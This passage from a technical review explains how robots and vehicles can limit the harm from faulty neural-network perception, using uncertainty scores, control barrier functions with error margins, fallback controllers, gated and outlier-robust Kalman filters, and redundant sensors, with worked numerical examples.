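They also use accepted estimates as training labels for new video, so they needed to label only 30 frames by hand to adapt the networks to real images. This extends the training data to new conditions, but a wrong estimate that passes the check becomes a wrong label.

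The strength of such a check depends on the data it compares the pose with. Measured 3D points come from a sensor, but the carton's corners come from networks that can themselves fail on unfamiliar images. The tests would usually catch random errors in the corners, because these rarely fit a rigid shape in two views. But if the networks find the corners of a nearby carton of the same kind in both images, every test can pass even though the estimate accurately describes the wrong carton.

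## Widening the error margin when the network is uncertain

Most scenes contain no object of known shape that a program could use to check the network's output. An engineer can still try to estimate how far to trust that output by computing a score for each image that rises when the image is unfamiliar. The controller can then keep further away from obstacles while the score is high. This method doesn't require knowing true positions on the road or listing the possible weather conditions. However, the score must also rise with the network's error, and an engineer can check that only on images where the error is known.

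### Scores for unfamiliar images

One such score comes from a deep ensemble, which is several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks agree on familiar images because the training data determine the answer there, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. For example, five copies of the lane network might output 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 m on a dry road, and 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.20 m on a wet night. The variance of the outputs would rise from 0.0002 to 0.15 m², about 700-fold. As Rabiee and Biswas point out, memory use and computing time grow in proportion to the number of networks.

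SCOD (Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection) needs only one network, which can be one that is already trained. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) report in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* that it detects unfamiliar inputs as well as existing methods or better, with less computing. To illustrate the idea, suppose a network's output is w₁a + w₂b, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and a and b are features of the image. If b was zero in every training image, the data determine w₁ but leave w₂ free. On a new image with b = 1, the output depends on w₂, so networks that fit the training data equally well would give different outputs.

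Before use, SCOD computes which changes to the network's weights would alter its output on the training images, and stores a compressed "sketch" of the result. For each new image, it computes which weight changes would alter the output there. The uncertainty score is high if many of these changes would have little effect on the output for the training images.

Both scores measure how loosely the training data constrain the output, not the error itself. In introspective perception, Rabiee and Biswas trained a second model to predict the distribution of the errors from the raw sensor data. The training needs no human labels, because a robot's sensors provide overlapping information, and inconsistencies between sensors or between successive moments reveal errors. They applied the method to stereo depth estimation and visual mapping, and used the predictions to significantly reduce a robot's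 state estimation errors.

A second model can learn to predict errors that an ensemble would miss. If a reflection causes the same error in all five networks, their outputs agree, but a second model trained on similar reflections can still predict a large error. It needs such examples in its training data, though, and a new kind of failure may be missing from both models' training data.

### Control barrier functions

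To use a score, the controller needs a rule that turns an error margin into a command. A safety filter provides one. It is a program that changes a control command as little as possible to keep the system out of unsafe states, and many safety filters rely on a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set of states and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the filter permits a command only if

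h′ ≥ −κh

where h′ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and κ is a positive constant. The function qualifies as a control barrier function only if some command meets this condition in every safe state.

Suppose a car approaches a parked van and must stay at least 2 m away. If d is the distance to the van, then h = d − 2. The command is the car's speed v, so h′ = −v, and for κ = 1 per second the condition becomes v ≤ d − 2. The car may drive at up to 3 m/s at a distance of 5 m, but only at up to 1 m/s at 3 m. If the main controller commands 4 m/s at 5 m, the filter reduces this to 3 m/s, but it leaves a command of 2 m/s unchanged. The permitted speed falls to zero as the distance approaches 2 m, so the car never gets closer than that.

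This argument requires the true distance. If the estimate is 5 m but could be wrong by 0.5 m, the van may be only 4.5 m away, and the filter should permit at most 2.5 m/s. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this to nonlinear systems. Their condition, for an estimate x̂ with an error of at most ε, is

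h′(x̂, u) − ε (L₁ + L₂|u|) ≥ −κh(x̂)

The constant L₁ limits how fast the terms without the command u can change with the state, and L₂ does the same for the command's effect on h. For the van, L₁ is 1 per second and L₂ is zero, which gives v ≤ d̂ − 2 − ε, as expected. The system provably stays in the safe set if the error never exceeds ε and every command meets the condition. A computer can find the nearest permitted command while the vehicle moves, because the problem is convex.

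The L₂ term penalises large commands because an error in the state also makes a command's effect uncertain. If ε is so large that a command might either raise or lower h, no command is sure to help, and the system is safe only if it would stay safe without any command. Each state therefore has a largest tolerable error.

Dean and colleagues use this limit to decide where to collect training data. In their model, the error is at most a constant plus σ/√N, where N is the number of training images from nearby states. If the constant is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, keeping the error below 0.2 takes more than 25 nearby images, while keeping it below 0.35 takes more than 4. Engineers should therefore collect the most images where the tolerable error is smallest.

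The robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When the measured angle was shifted by a constant 0.2 (apparently in radians), an ordinary safety filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images supplied the position and angle. The robust filter again assumed an error of at most ε = 0.2, and the largest error on its run was 0.201. The assumed limit was almost exactly right, but only because the camera and lighting were the same as in training, and nobody knows what value of ε to use for unfamiliar images.

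### A margin proportional to the score

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2026) replace the fixed ε with a margin that scales with the score. For familiar inputs whose true states are known, they compute the ratio of the network's error to the score, separately for each component of the state. They discard inputs with unusual scores, because a score near zero would make the ratio very large, and keep the largest remaining ratio for each component. While the vehicle is moving, the program multiplies these ratios by the current score, combines the results into one number, and passes it to the filter as ε.

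Conformal calibration can use the same ratio but takes a percentile instead of the maximum. Yun and Azizan chose the maximum because a percentile's coverage would not hold on OOD inputs anyway.

Their first test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a lidar instead of a camera. A network estimated the distance and angle to a single obstacle from 1,080 laser readings. They calibrated on 40,000 scans and kept 34,076 of them. With SCOD, the largest ratios were 0.0369 for distance and 0.0178 for angle. The average score was 4.28 on familiar scans and about 2.5 times as high on unfamiliar ones.

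| Quantity | Familiar scan | Unfamiliar scan |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD score | 4.28 | 10.7 |
| Distance margin | 0.0369 × 4.28 = 0.16 m | 0.0369 × 10.7 = 0.39 m |
| Angle margin | 0.0178 × 4.28 = 0.08 rad (4°) | 0.0178 × 10.7 = 0.19 rad (11°) |
| Combined margin ε | √(0.16² + 0.08²) = 0.18 | √(0.39² + 0.19²) = 0.44 |

The barrier function for the car is the angle by which its heading clears the edge of the obstacle. Yun and Azizan draw the smallest circle that encloses the obstacle, with radius r, and set

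h = |angle to the centre| − arcsin(r/d)

For this car, κ and L₁ were both 4, and L₂ was 0.4. If the car drives at 3 m/s without changing its clearance angle, h′ is zero and the condition becomes 4h ≥ ε(4 + 0.4 × 3), or h ≥ 1.3ε. The heading must then clear the obstacle by about 13° on a familiar scan and about 33° on an unfamiliar one.

### The car and the quadruped

The training obstacles were circles with radii of 10 to 50 cm. In the OOD test, the obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The main controller steered straight for a goal behind the obstacle, so the safety filter had to intervene. Yun and Azizan ran 1,000 drives for each row of the table. A deadlock means the car neither collided nor reached the goal. The last two columns give the share of time steps in which the true value lay within the margin.

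| Safety filter | Obstacles | Reached goal | Deadlock | Collision | Distance covered | Angle covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Ordinary | OOD | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – | – |
| Adaptive, SCOD | OOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.58% | 54.35% |
| Adaptive, SCOD, outliers kept | OOD | 28.3% | 71.7% | 0% | 57.25% | 79.75% |
| Adaptive, ensemble | OOD | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.27% | 99.99% |

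The ensemble caused deadlocks because its scores were often at least ten times as high on unfamiliar scans as on familiar ones. Its average margin on familiar scans was about 0.20 radians, close to SCOD's, so a tenfold increase would give about 2.0 radians, or 115°. The filter would then have required the car to face away from the obstacle, and therefore away from the goal behind it. The scores rose this much partly because they are variances. When the networks' outputs spread twice as far apart, the variance and the margin quadruple, whereas a score based on the standard deviation would only double.

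In the row with the outliers kept, the largest distance ratio was 0.0857 instead of 0.0369, and the car got stuck in most drives. The "worst" ratio is therefore the largest only among the scans the engineer chose to keep. Yun and Azizan treat the cut-off for discarding outliers as a setting for adjusting how conservative the filter is.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a colour camera. The network had been trained on high-contrast images of a sphere. For the OOD test, Yun and Azizan washed out the images to imitate dense fog and replaced the sphere with a cube one metre wide. The main controller was designed to steer the robot into the obstacle. Each condition had 100 trials. With the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 2% of familiar trials and 97% of OOD trials. The adaptive filter, with either score, prevented every collision in the OOD trials.

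However, the robot had no goal to reach, so one that stopped or backed away would have passed. The experiments are good evidence for having a margin but little evidence for varying it, because Yun and Azizan did not test a filter with a larger, fixed margin in either one. A constant ε of 0.44 might have prevented the car's collisions equally well. An adaptive margin should let the vehicle move more freely when the input is familiar, but Yun and Azizan do not report how the adaptive filter performed on familiar inputs.

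### How the car stayed safe with a margin that was too small

With SCOD, the distance margin contained the true distance in only about a fifth of the time steps. The safety theorem requires that the error never exceed ε, so its condition was almost certainly not met, yet the car had no collisions in 1,000 drives.

The main reason is probably geometric. Suppose the enclosing circle has a radius of 1 m and its centre is 5 m away, but the network outputs 6 m. This 1 m error far exceeds the 0.39 m margin. But seen from the car, the circle's edge is arcsin(1/5) = 11.5° from its centre, and the filter computes arcsin(1/6) = 9.6°. The filter therefore overestimates the clearance by only 2°, while the margin adds about 33°. Yun and Azizan's combined margin treats a metre of distance error like a radian of angle error, although at this range the metre matters about 25 times less. The surplus can absorb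 errors in the angle. For example, an angle error of 0.3 radians exceeds the angle margin of 0.19 but is within the combined margin of 0.44.

An error can also be harmless if it makes the obstacle seem closer to the car's path than it is. The filter recomputes the command at every step, so a brief error in the dangerous direction does not necessarily cause a collision. Yun and Azizan gave the filter the true radius of each obstacle, which a car on a real road would have to estimate.

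None of this would help the car approaching the van, because its safe speed depends only on the distance between them. If the van is 3 m away and the network outputs 5 m, a margin of 0.39 m permits 5 − 2 − 0.39 = 2.61 m/s, when only 1 m/s is safe. A lack of collisions in one task is therefore weak evidence of safety in another task where different errors matter.

The poor coverage also confirms an objection to the method, which assumes that the ratio of error to score computed on familiar inputs stays the same on unfamiliar ones. In the car test, the errors grew faster than the scores. Even when the outliers were kept, which more than doubled the ratio, the error margin covered the true distance in only 57% of time steps.

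A network that is confidently wrong is even more dangerous. If it misjudges the distance by 3 m but the scan gets an ordinary score of 4.28, the margin is only 16 cm. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that safety depends on how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. In the car test, the AUROC was 0.956 for SCOD and 0.997 for the ensemble. Both values are excellent, but they apply only to the squares, triangles and stars used in that test.

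Even a valid margin would not have given these filters a strict safety guarantee, because they can violate their safety condition. Yun and Azizan, like Dean and colleagues before them, allow this, with a large penalty, so that the optimisation always has a solution.

### What a detector can learn

A detector trained only on familiar images must also classify kinds of images that were not in its training data. Suppose no training image shows snow. Snow may be a rare but normal condition that did not occur while the engineers were recording, or it may be a condition the detector should reject. The training images are the same in both cases, so the detector gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

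In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when more training data can overcome this problem. They ask whether an algorithm can approach the best possible detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given class. They prove that no algorithm can do this for all pairs if the two distributions can overlap. Even when the distributions are separate, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to do it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice.

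They also find cases where detectors work well, such as unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that engineers should design detectors for particular situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection is learnable under natural assumptions. Suppose every unfamiliar image is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept a new image if it lies within τ of some training image and reject it otherwise. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of image do not overlap and the probability density of either kind changes smoothly. The paper also strengthens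 one of the negative results by proving that a lack of overlap is not sufficient by itself.

In general, the number of training images these methods need depends on the unknown distribution, so an engineer can't calculate it beforehand. Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate the number in advance if the familiar images also all lie within a region of limited size. The assumption that a gap separates familiar images from the rest is plausible for a camera that suddenly shows a different kind of scene. It fails at dusk, when the images change gradually from day to night.

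Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more practical criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that the usual scores for image classifiers measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some scores measure whether the network's internal features are unusual, but a network learns only the features that its task requires, and an unfamiliar object may share them. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, a standard feature-based score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Other scores measure how uncertain the network is about the label, but a classifier trained only on cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane as one of them.

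In tests of 14 networks trained on a large image collection, uncertainty thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. These thresholds would be impractical on a vehicle too, because at ten frames per second, rejecting 5% of familiar images means one false alarm every two seconds.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty. More training data constrains the weights more tightly, so the plausible networks come to agree on all images, including unfamiliar ones. In their experiment with a classifier's last layer, more training data made unfamiliar images harder to detect. Detection improved with larger general-purpose networks, but slowly. Even with the largest one they tested, a version of DINOv2, a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 0.95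 on a difficult test, because some unfamiliar images had nearly the same features as familiar ones.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for some of these failures. It proves, for an idealised form of training, that a network trained on data from a single domain discards whatever identifies that domain. For instance, a network trained only on X-rays does not need to represent the fact that they are X-rays. By the same reasoning, a lane network trained only on dry roads need not represent wetness, so a wet road could produce ordinary internal features and a low score.

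Faulty tests explain some other poor results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper describes Li and colleagues' benchmarks as clean and its own finding as complementary to theirs.

Part of the criticism matters less in state estimation, because an unfamiliar input is a problem for a filter only if it makes the network's output wrong. If the lane network gives the right distance under a strange sky, failing to flag the sky as unfamiliar does no harm. The criticism about confident errors still applies in full, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake.

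The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform other detectors but need complete and correctly labelled data. According to Li and colleagues, they work only when the unfamiliar inputs encountered later resemble those examples, an assumption that is often unrealistic for a car.

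Detection can still be useful on real machines. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) monitored a humanoid robot for departures from its normal behaviour and detected 89% of the OOD cases in 78 hardware trials, with few false alarms.

### After the alarm

A robot must still act when an alarm suggests that its perception has failed. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together, and judge a detector by its effect on the whole system. The car test supports this view, because the car reached its goal about a third as often with the ensemble as with SCOD, even though the ensemble had the higher AUROC. How much an error matters also depends on the situation. In their example of a delivery drone, failing to see a distant bird matters less than failing to see a nearby tree.

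Widening the margin keeps the vehicle working only while the estimate still contains some information and there is enough room. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m passage has 50 cm on each side, so with a margin of 60 cm no position is acceptable. Slowing down shortens the braking distance (at half the speed, a car needs about a quarter of the distance) and allows time for the view to improve. It doesn't correct the estimate, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. As Sinha and colleagues note, a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip, so an alarm caused by fog, and the measures taken in response, could last until the end of the drive.

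A fallback must work without the failed network. Legged robots can fall back on feeling their way with sensors in their joints and body. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk both with and without information about the terrain ahead. They then trained a second network to extract that information from a depth camera and to estimate its own uncertainty. A learned gate uses this uncertainty to compute a reliability score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the camera input when the score falls below 0.5 and restores it only at 0.8 or above, so that the robot does not switch back and forth.

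They tested the robot in simulation on five kinds of terrain, with severely corrupted depth images. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot crossed the terrain.

| Terrain | No fallback training | Fallback training, no gate | Fallback training and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
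| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from learning to walk without the camera. The gate, which depends on the uncertainty score, added 4 to 22 percentage points. The corruptions were stronger versions of those used in training, although the gate also rejected two patterns that did not appear in training.

Wang and colleagues tested the real robot by covering the lens, shining a flashlight into it and waving a mirror in front of it, among other disturbances. The robot failed only on stairs under strong motion blur, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. They left gaps and high platforms out of the corruption tests because a robot can't prepare for a jump without seeing the obstacle. The fallback can therefore replace the camera only on terrain the robot could cross without seeing it. They caution that the uncertainty score is a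 relative signal for triggering the fallback, not a calibrated measure of error.

A sensitive alarm can trigger the fallback in most cases. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests a learned controller for an electricity network that switches to a conventional optimisation program when its epistemic uncertainty is high. At one setting, the conventional program took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost caused by violated operating limits in critical states. At a less sensitive setting, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of that cost.

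A drone over a city has no equally simple fallback, because a safe landing place depends on what is below. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that prepares for this during normal flight. A vision-language model identifies possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, and another model lists dangers to avoid, such as fire or people nearby. Finding landing places took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, too slow for an emergency. After an alarm, the drone only had to check the stored places against the stored dangers, which took 0.01 seconds, and plan a path, which took 1.3 seconds on average. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 13 m in that time.

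In simulation, the method produced more successful and safer landing plans than two earlier methods. In the real-world tests, the drone got its position from a motion-capture system, so the tests did not include errors in its own state estimate. Ganai and colleagues also assume that a separate monitor raises the alarm. If that monitor relies on the perception network's uncertainty and the network is confidently wrong, the drone never uses the plan it has prepared.

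## Filters that limit the damage from bad measurements

A filter predicts each reading before it arrives and often receives readings from several sensors. It can compare a network's output with these predictions and other readings to reduce the effect of a bad output, and this requires no information about how the network produced it. The comparison can help even when the network gives a wrong output with high confidence, which a score computed inside the network would not reveal.

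### The innovation gate

An innovation gate discards a reading that lies too far from the filter's prediction. The filter squares the innovation ν and divides by its expected variance, V = C P⁻Cᵀ + R. For a reading with several components, it computes νᵀV⁻¹ν instead. If the filter's models are right, this number follows a chi-squared distribution, so an engineer can look up the threshold that 95% of readings should stay below, which is 3.84 for a reading with one component.

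Suppose the prediction and the sensor each have a variance of 1 m², so V is 2 m². The gate then accepts any innovation up to √(3.84 × 2) = 2.77 m. It would reject a reading 10 m off. But readings with a steady bias of 1 m and no other error always pass, because the innovation starts at 1 m and shrinks as the estimate moves towards the biased readings.

*FusionCore* (2026) describes a robot navigation filter that applies a gate to every sensor and leaves the state unchanged when it rejects a reading. By default, its gates for satellite positions and headings should accept 99.9% of correct readings. The gate for wheel encoders is stricter, at 99%, because encoders produce so many readings that losing one has little effect.

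A gate can also reject good readings and so preserve a wrong estimate. In the lane filter, V is 0.050 m², and a 99% gate accepts innovations up to 58 cm. Suppose the light fades over a minute and the network's bias grows slowly to 1 m. The innovations stay tiny, so every reading passes and the estimate ends up about 1 m off. When the car then enters a lit street, the network's outputs are correct again, but the innovation is now 1 m in the other direction, so the gate rejects them.

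When the filter rejects a reading, it relies only on its motion model, which adds 0.002 m² to the predicted variance per cycle and so widens the gate. In the noise-free case, the filter rejects 51 readings, about five seconds' worth, before it accepts one. By then the gain has risen from 0.2 to 0.74, so the estimate jumps 74 cm in a single cycle. If Q were zero, the gate would never widen and the estimate would stay wrong.

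The same gate protects a correct estimate for five seconds when the network's readings suddenly become wrong by 1 m. The innovations are the same size in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether the readings have just become wrong or just become right. Restarting the filter from the camera after a run of rejections speeds up recovery in the lit street, but it also makes the filter adopt the wrong position sooner when the network fails.

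Gating also interferes with a common test of the filter's settings. Engineers average ν²/V over many cycles and expect a result near 1 for a reading with one component. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that this comparison is invalid for readings a gate has accepted, because the gate has removed the largest innovations. With a 95% gate and normally distributed innovations, the average for a correct filter is 0.76. If the true innovation variance is twice V, the average is 0.99, so an overconfident filter appears to be correctly tuned.

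### Bounded influence

A gate gives each reading either its full weight or none. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, reduce the weight gradually instead. Their weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF) is a Kalman filter with one change. Before each correction, it multiplies the noise covariance R by

1 + |ν|²/c²

where c is a distance that the engineer chooses. An innovation much smaller than c hardly changes R. At an innovation of c, the filter doubles R, and at 10c it multiplies R by 101.

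Suppose that the predicted state is 0 with a variance of 1, R is also 1, and c is 2. The Kalman filter moves the estimate to y/2 for a reading y. With WoLF the new estimate is

y / (2 + y²/4)

| Reading | Kalman estimate | WoLF estimate | WoLF variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

As the reading grows, the WoLF estimate peaks at 0.71 and then falls, so a reading of 100 has less effect than a reading of 1. After a reading of 100, the variance is still almost 1, as it should be, because the filter gives that reading almost no weight. The Kalman filter's variance would be 0.5 whatever the reading was.

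Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that a corrupted reading, however large, can change WoLF's result only by a bounded amount. They compare the probability distributions a filter produces from a correct reading and from a corrupted one, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions. For the Kalman filter, this difference grows without limit as the corrupted reading gets larger.

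They also test a version with a sharp cut-off, which ignores any reading whose squared innovation, divided by R, exceeds a threshold. Unlike the gate described above, this cut-off does not depend on the predicted variance, so it never widens. If the estimate is wrong by more than the cut-off, the filter could keep rejecting correct readings indefinitely. The gradual version recovers slowly, but it always gives a correct reading some weight.

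WoLF was tested on tracking an object that moves in a plane at nearly constant velocity, using noisy position measurements. The test included 500 trials of 1,000 steps for each of two kinds of corrupted measurement. When the noise had heavy tails, both versions of WoLF followed the object more closely than two earlier robust filters, which did little better than the Kalman filter. When 5% of the measurements were centred on twice the true position, WoLF and one of the earlier filters tracked the object correctly. The sharp cut-off occasionally produced very large errors here, as one would expect if it sometimes locked in a wrong estimate. WoLF took no longer to run than a Kalman filter, while the earlier robust filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long.

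Two further tests used much larger states. In one, the filter trained a small neural network on data in which each value had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random number between −50 and 50. Only WoLF was both faster and more accurate than the gradient-based training used for comparison. The other used a 100-component model of the atmosphere, and each measurement had a 0.1% chance of reading 100. Weighted filters were less sensitive to the choice of c than a filter that clipped large innovations at c.

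All of these corruptions occurred at random and independently at each step, but a network on a wet night may be wrong in the same direction in every frame. Suppose a parked car is at 0, the motion model adds a variance of 0.25 per cycle, and the network outputs 10 m every time. With the settings above, WoLF has moved the estimate only 0.37 m after the first reading, but 7.4 m after ten readings and 9.8 m after fifteen. Because the early readings get little weight, the predicted variance grows, which increases the gain. As the estimate approaches the readings, the innovations shrink and the readings get their full weight.

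A growing bias can move the estimate even further. If every reading lies 2.83 m beyond the latest prediction, each one moves the estimate by 0.71 m, or 71 m after 100 readings. Kulkarni and colleagues note that robust Kalman filters cope with occasional outliers but are less effective against persistent biases. The WoLF paper lists other limits, including the assumptions that R is known and that the state's distribution has a single peak.

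Bako, Nadri and colleagues (2024), in *Proximal observers for secure state estimation*, make the assumption of rare errors explicit. They divide the measurement error into a dense part, which is always present but reasonably small, and a sparse part, which is usually zero but can otherwise be arbitrarily large. Their observer picks the estimate that minimises its squared distance from the prediction plus a penalty for disagreeing with the reading. For one state component, with a penalty of λ times the absolute disagreement, it minimises

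½(x̂ − x̂⁻)² + λ|y − x̂|

The solution moves the estimate toward the reading by at most λ, which limits the damage from a single wild reading. But a bias in every frame belongs to the dense part of the error, which the method requires to be small.

A filter that ignores isolated outliers also has to recognise lasting changes. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, combines WoLF with a method for detecting abrupt changes in the process that generates the data. In a test with heavy-tailed noise, the detector without WoLF divided the data into too many segments. With a camera, a lasting shift in the readings may come from the car or from the network, and distinguishing the two with such a detector would require another sensor.

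### Redundant sensors

If three sensors measure a car's position without noise and at most one is wrong, the majority must be right. If they read 2, 2 and 7 m, for example, the car is at 2 m. If there were only two sensors and they read 2 and 7 m, we couldn't tell which one was wrong.

Suppose that up to q sensors in a noiseless linear system are wrong by any amount, and nobody knows which. An estimator can recover the state exactly if and only if the sensors left after removing any 2q of them still determine it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) credits this result to Fawzi and colleagues and calls the condition 2q-sparse observability.

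To prove the rule, suppose two different states each fit all but at most q of the sensors. Together they conflict with at most 2q sensors, so both fit all the remaining sensors. But the remaining sensors determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

If the condition fails, two different states, A and B, give the same readings on all but some 2q sensors. Suppose q of those sensors give readings that match A and the other q give readings that match B. Either group could be the wrong one, so no program can determine whether the state is A or B.

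Three position sensors satisfy the rule for q = 1, because any one of them still gives the position after the other two are removed. Two cameras and a wheel-speed sensor don't satisfy it, because removing both cameras leaves only the speed. The wheel-speed sensor could reveal a sudden jump in one camera's output, but not an offset that was there from the start.

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, studies what remains possible when more sensors are wrong. In one example, two of three sensors are wrong, and each sensor alone can determine an object's position and speed. The sensors give the same speed but positions of 1, 3 and 4, of which 1 is correct. Liu proves that the true state is always on such a list and describes it as correctable. However, the readings are not enough to tell which position is correct, so the result is a set of candidates rather than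 an estimate.

Real sensors also have noise. Suppose each good sensor is within δ of the true position and at most one of three is wrong. The median of the three readings is also within δ of the truth, because it lies between two good readings or equals one of them. For example, if δ is 10 cm and the readings are 0.40, 0.55 and 3.90 m, the median is 0.55 m, so the car is between 0.45 and 0.65 m. The reading of 3.90 m is more than 20 cm from both of the others, so it must be the wrong one. The two good readings together narrow the position to between 0.45 and 0.50 m.

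A similar bound holds for linear systems in general. Let g be the largest distance between two states whose predicted readings differ by at most 1 on all but 2q sensors. Any state that fits all but q sensors to within δ is at most 2gδ from the true state, because both states fit all but at most 2q sensors to within δ, and their predicted readings on those sensors therefore differ by at most 2δ.

If g is very large, the bound may be useless even when the rule for noiseless sensors holds. Al-Eryani found a related problem in a model of a mobile phone network. An error of a fraction of a percent in the model changed the calculated number of tolerable wrong sensors by a factor of three. An engineer should therefore specify how large g may be before calculating how many sensors can fail.

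Normally distributed noise has no fixed limit δ, but an estimator can average it over time. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) run a separate Kalman filter on every set of sensors that could be the good ones. With three sensors and one wrong, this takes three filters, each using two sensors. The method averages the squared difference between each sensor's readings and its filter's estimates over a long window, then picks a pair for which both averages are as small as expected from noise alone.

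The chosen pair may include the wrong sensor, but it always includes a good one, whose readings match the estimate only if the estimate is close to the truth. Over a long enough window, the average squared error is therefore almost certainly no worse than that of a Kalman filter using the least informative pair of good sensors, up to an arbitrarily small margin. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because a wrong sensor might output only zeros and contribute no information. However, the number of filters grows quickly, and ten sensors with three wrong would require 120.

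An engineer may also know that certain sensors can't be affected by whatever disturbs the others. In Al-Eryani's example, trusting three counters raised the number of tolerable wrong channels from two to all six of the others, because the three could determine the state by themselves. If a car's sensors other than the camera could do this, the camera would improve accuracy, but safety would no longer depend on it.

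All these results depend on how many sensors are wrong at the same time, so adding networks helps only if they fail on different images. Suppose each of three networks makes a large error on 1% of images. If the errors are independent, at least two networks fail together on about 0.03% of images. If all three learned from the same dry-road pictures and fail on the same wet ones, the rate is 1%. The median is then wrong because the majority is wrong, and the program may discard the one sensor that is right.

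Two outputs of a network can look independent and still get worse together, as happened with Park and D'Amico's spacecraft network. One output stage finds known points on the satellite, and another outputs the pose directly. The two stages share most of the network and learned from the same renderings. On the "lightbox" photographs, their errors were only weakly correlated from image to image, so one was often right when the other was wrong. But on a sequence with the camera at a constant distance from the satellite, the mean orientation error rose from 2.4° on renderings to 17.2° on photographs for the first stage, and from 2.7° to 17.6° for the second.

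### Adjusting the noise covariance in flight

Park and D'Amico feed both outputs into an unscented Kalman filter and apply a 99% gate separately to each point, the position and the orientation. If the gate rejects everything, the filter relies on its motion model for that step. The network marks each point as a bright spot on a map of the image, and the spot's spread supplies R for that point. The direct output has no such spread, so for photographs they multiply its covariance on renderings by 1,000, which means the filter allows for errors about 32 times as large.

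The filter also adjusts Q during the flight. For a single state component, it estimates Q over a window of recent steps as the average of

Pₖ − A²Pₖ₋₁ + (Kₖνₖ)²

where P is the variance after each correction and Kν is the correction itself. In the settled lane filter, the two variances cancel. The average squared correction is 0.2² × 0.050 = 0.002 m², which is exactly the value of Q, as it should be. If the innovations double in size, the estimate of Q rises to 0.008 m². For the spacecraft, Park and D'Amico then find the covariance closest to this estimate that unmodelled accelerations and torques could produce.

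A larger Q gives the sensor more weight. In the lane filter, raising Q from 0.002 to 0.008 m² increases the gain from 0.2 to 0.36. This helps if the innovations grew because the car moved unexpectedly, but hurts if they grew because the network failed. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), on radio positioning, instead multiplies Q and R by the same factor, between 0.5 and 2. In a linear filter that has settled, this changes the reported accuracy but not the gain.

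Adjusting Q suits a satellite in orbit because its motion is predictable enough for the filter to average over many images. Park and D'Amico tested the filter on two sequences of photographs. In one, the camera stayed about 8 m from the slowly rotating satellite, and in the other it approached while the satellite tumbled. On the first sequence, the network's orientation errors averaged about 17°, but the filter's stayed below 2° once it settled. With a fixed Q, the result depended heavily on the value chosen for orientation. The adaptive filter settled to small errors from every starting value they tried, across a 100,000-fold range.

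The table compares the filter's errors in the second orbit with the docking requirements of an earlier mission, Orbital Express. It gives means and standard deviations.

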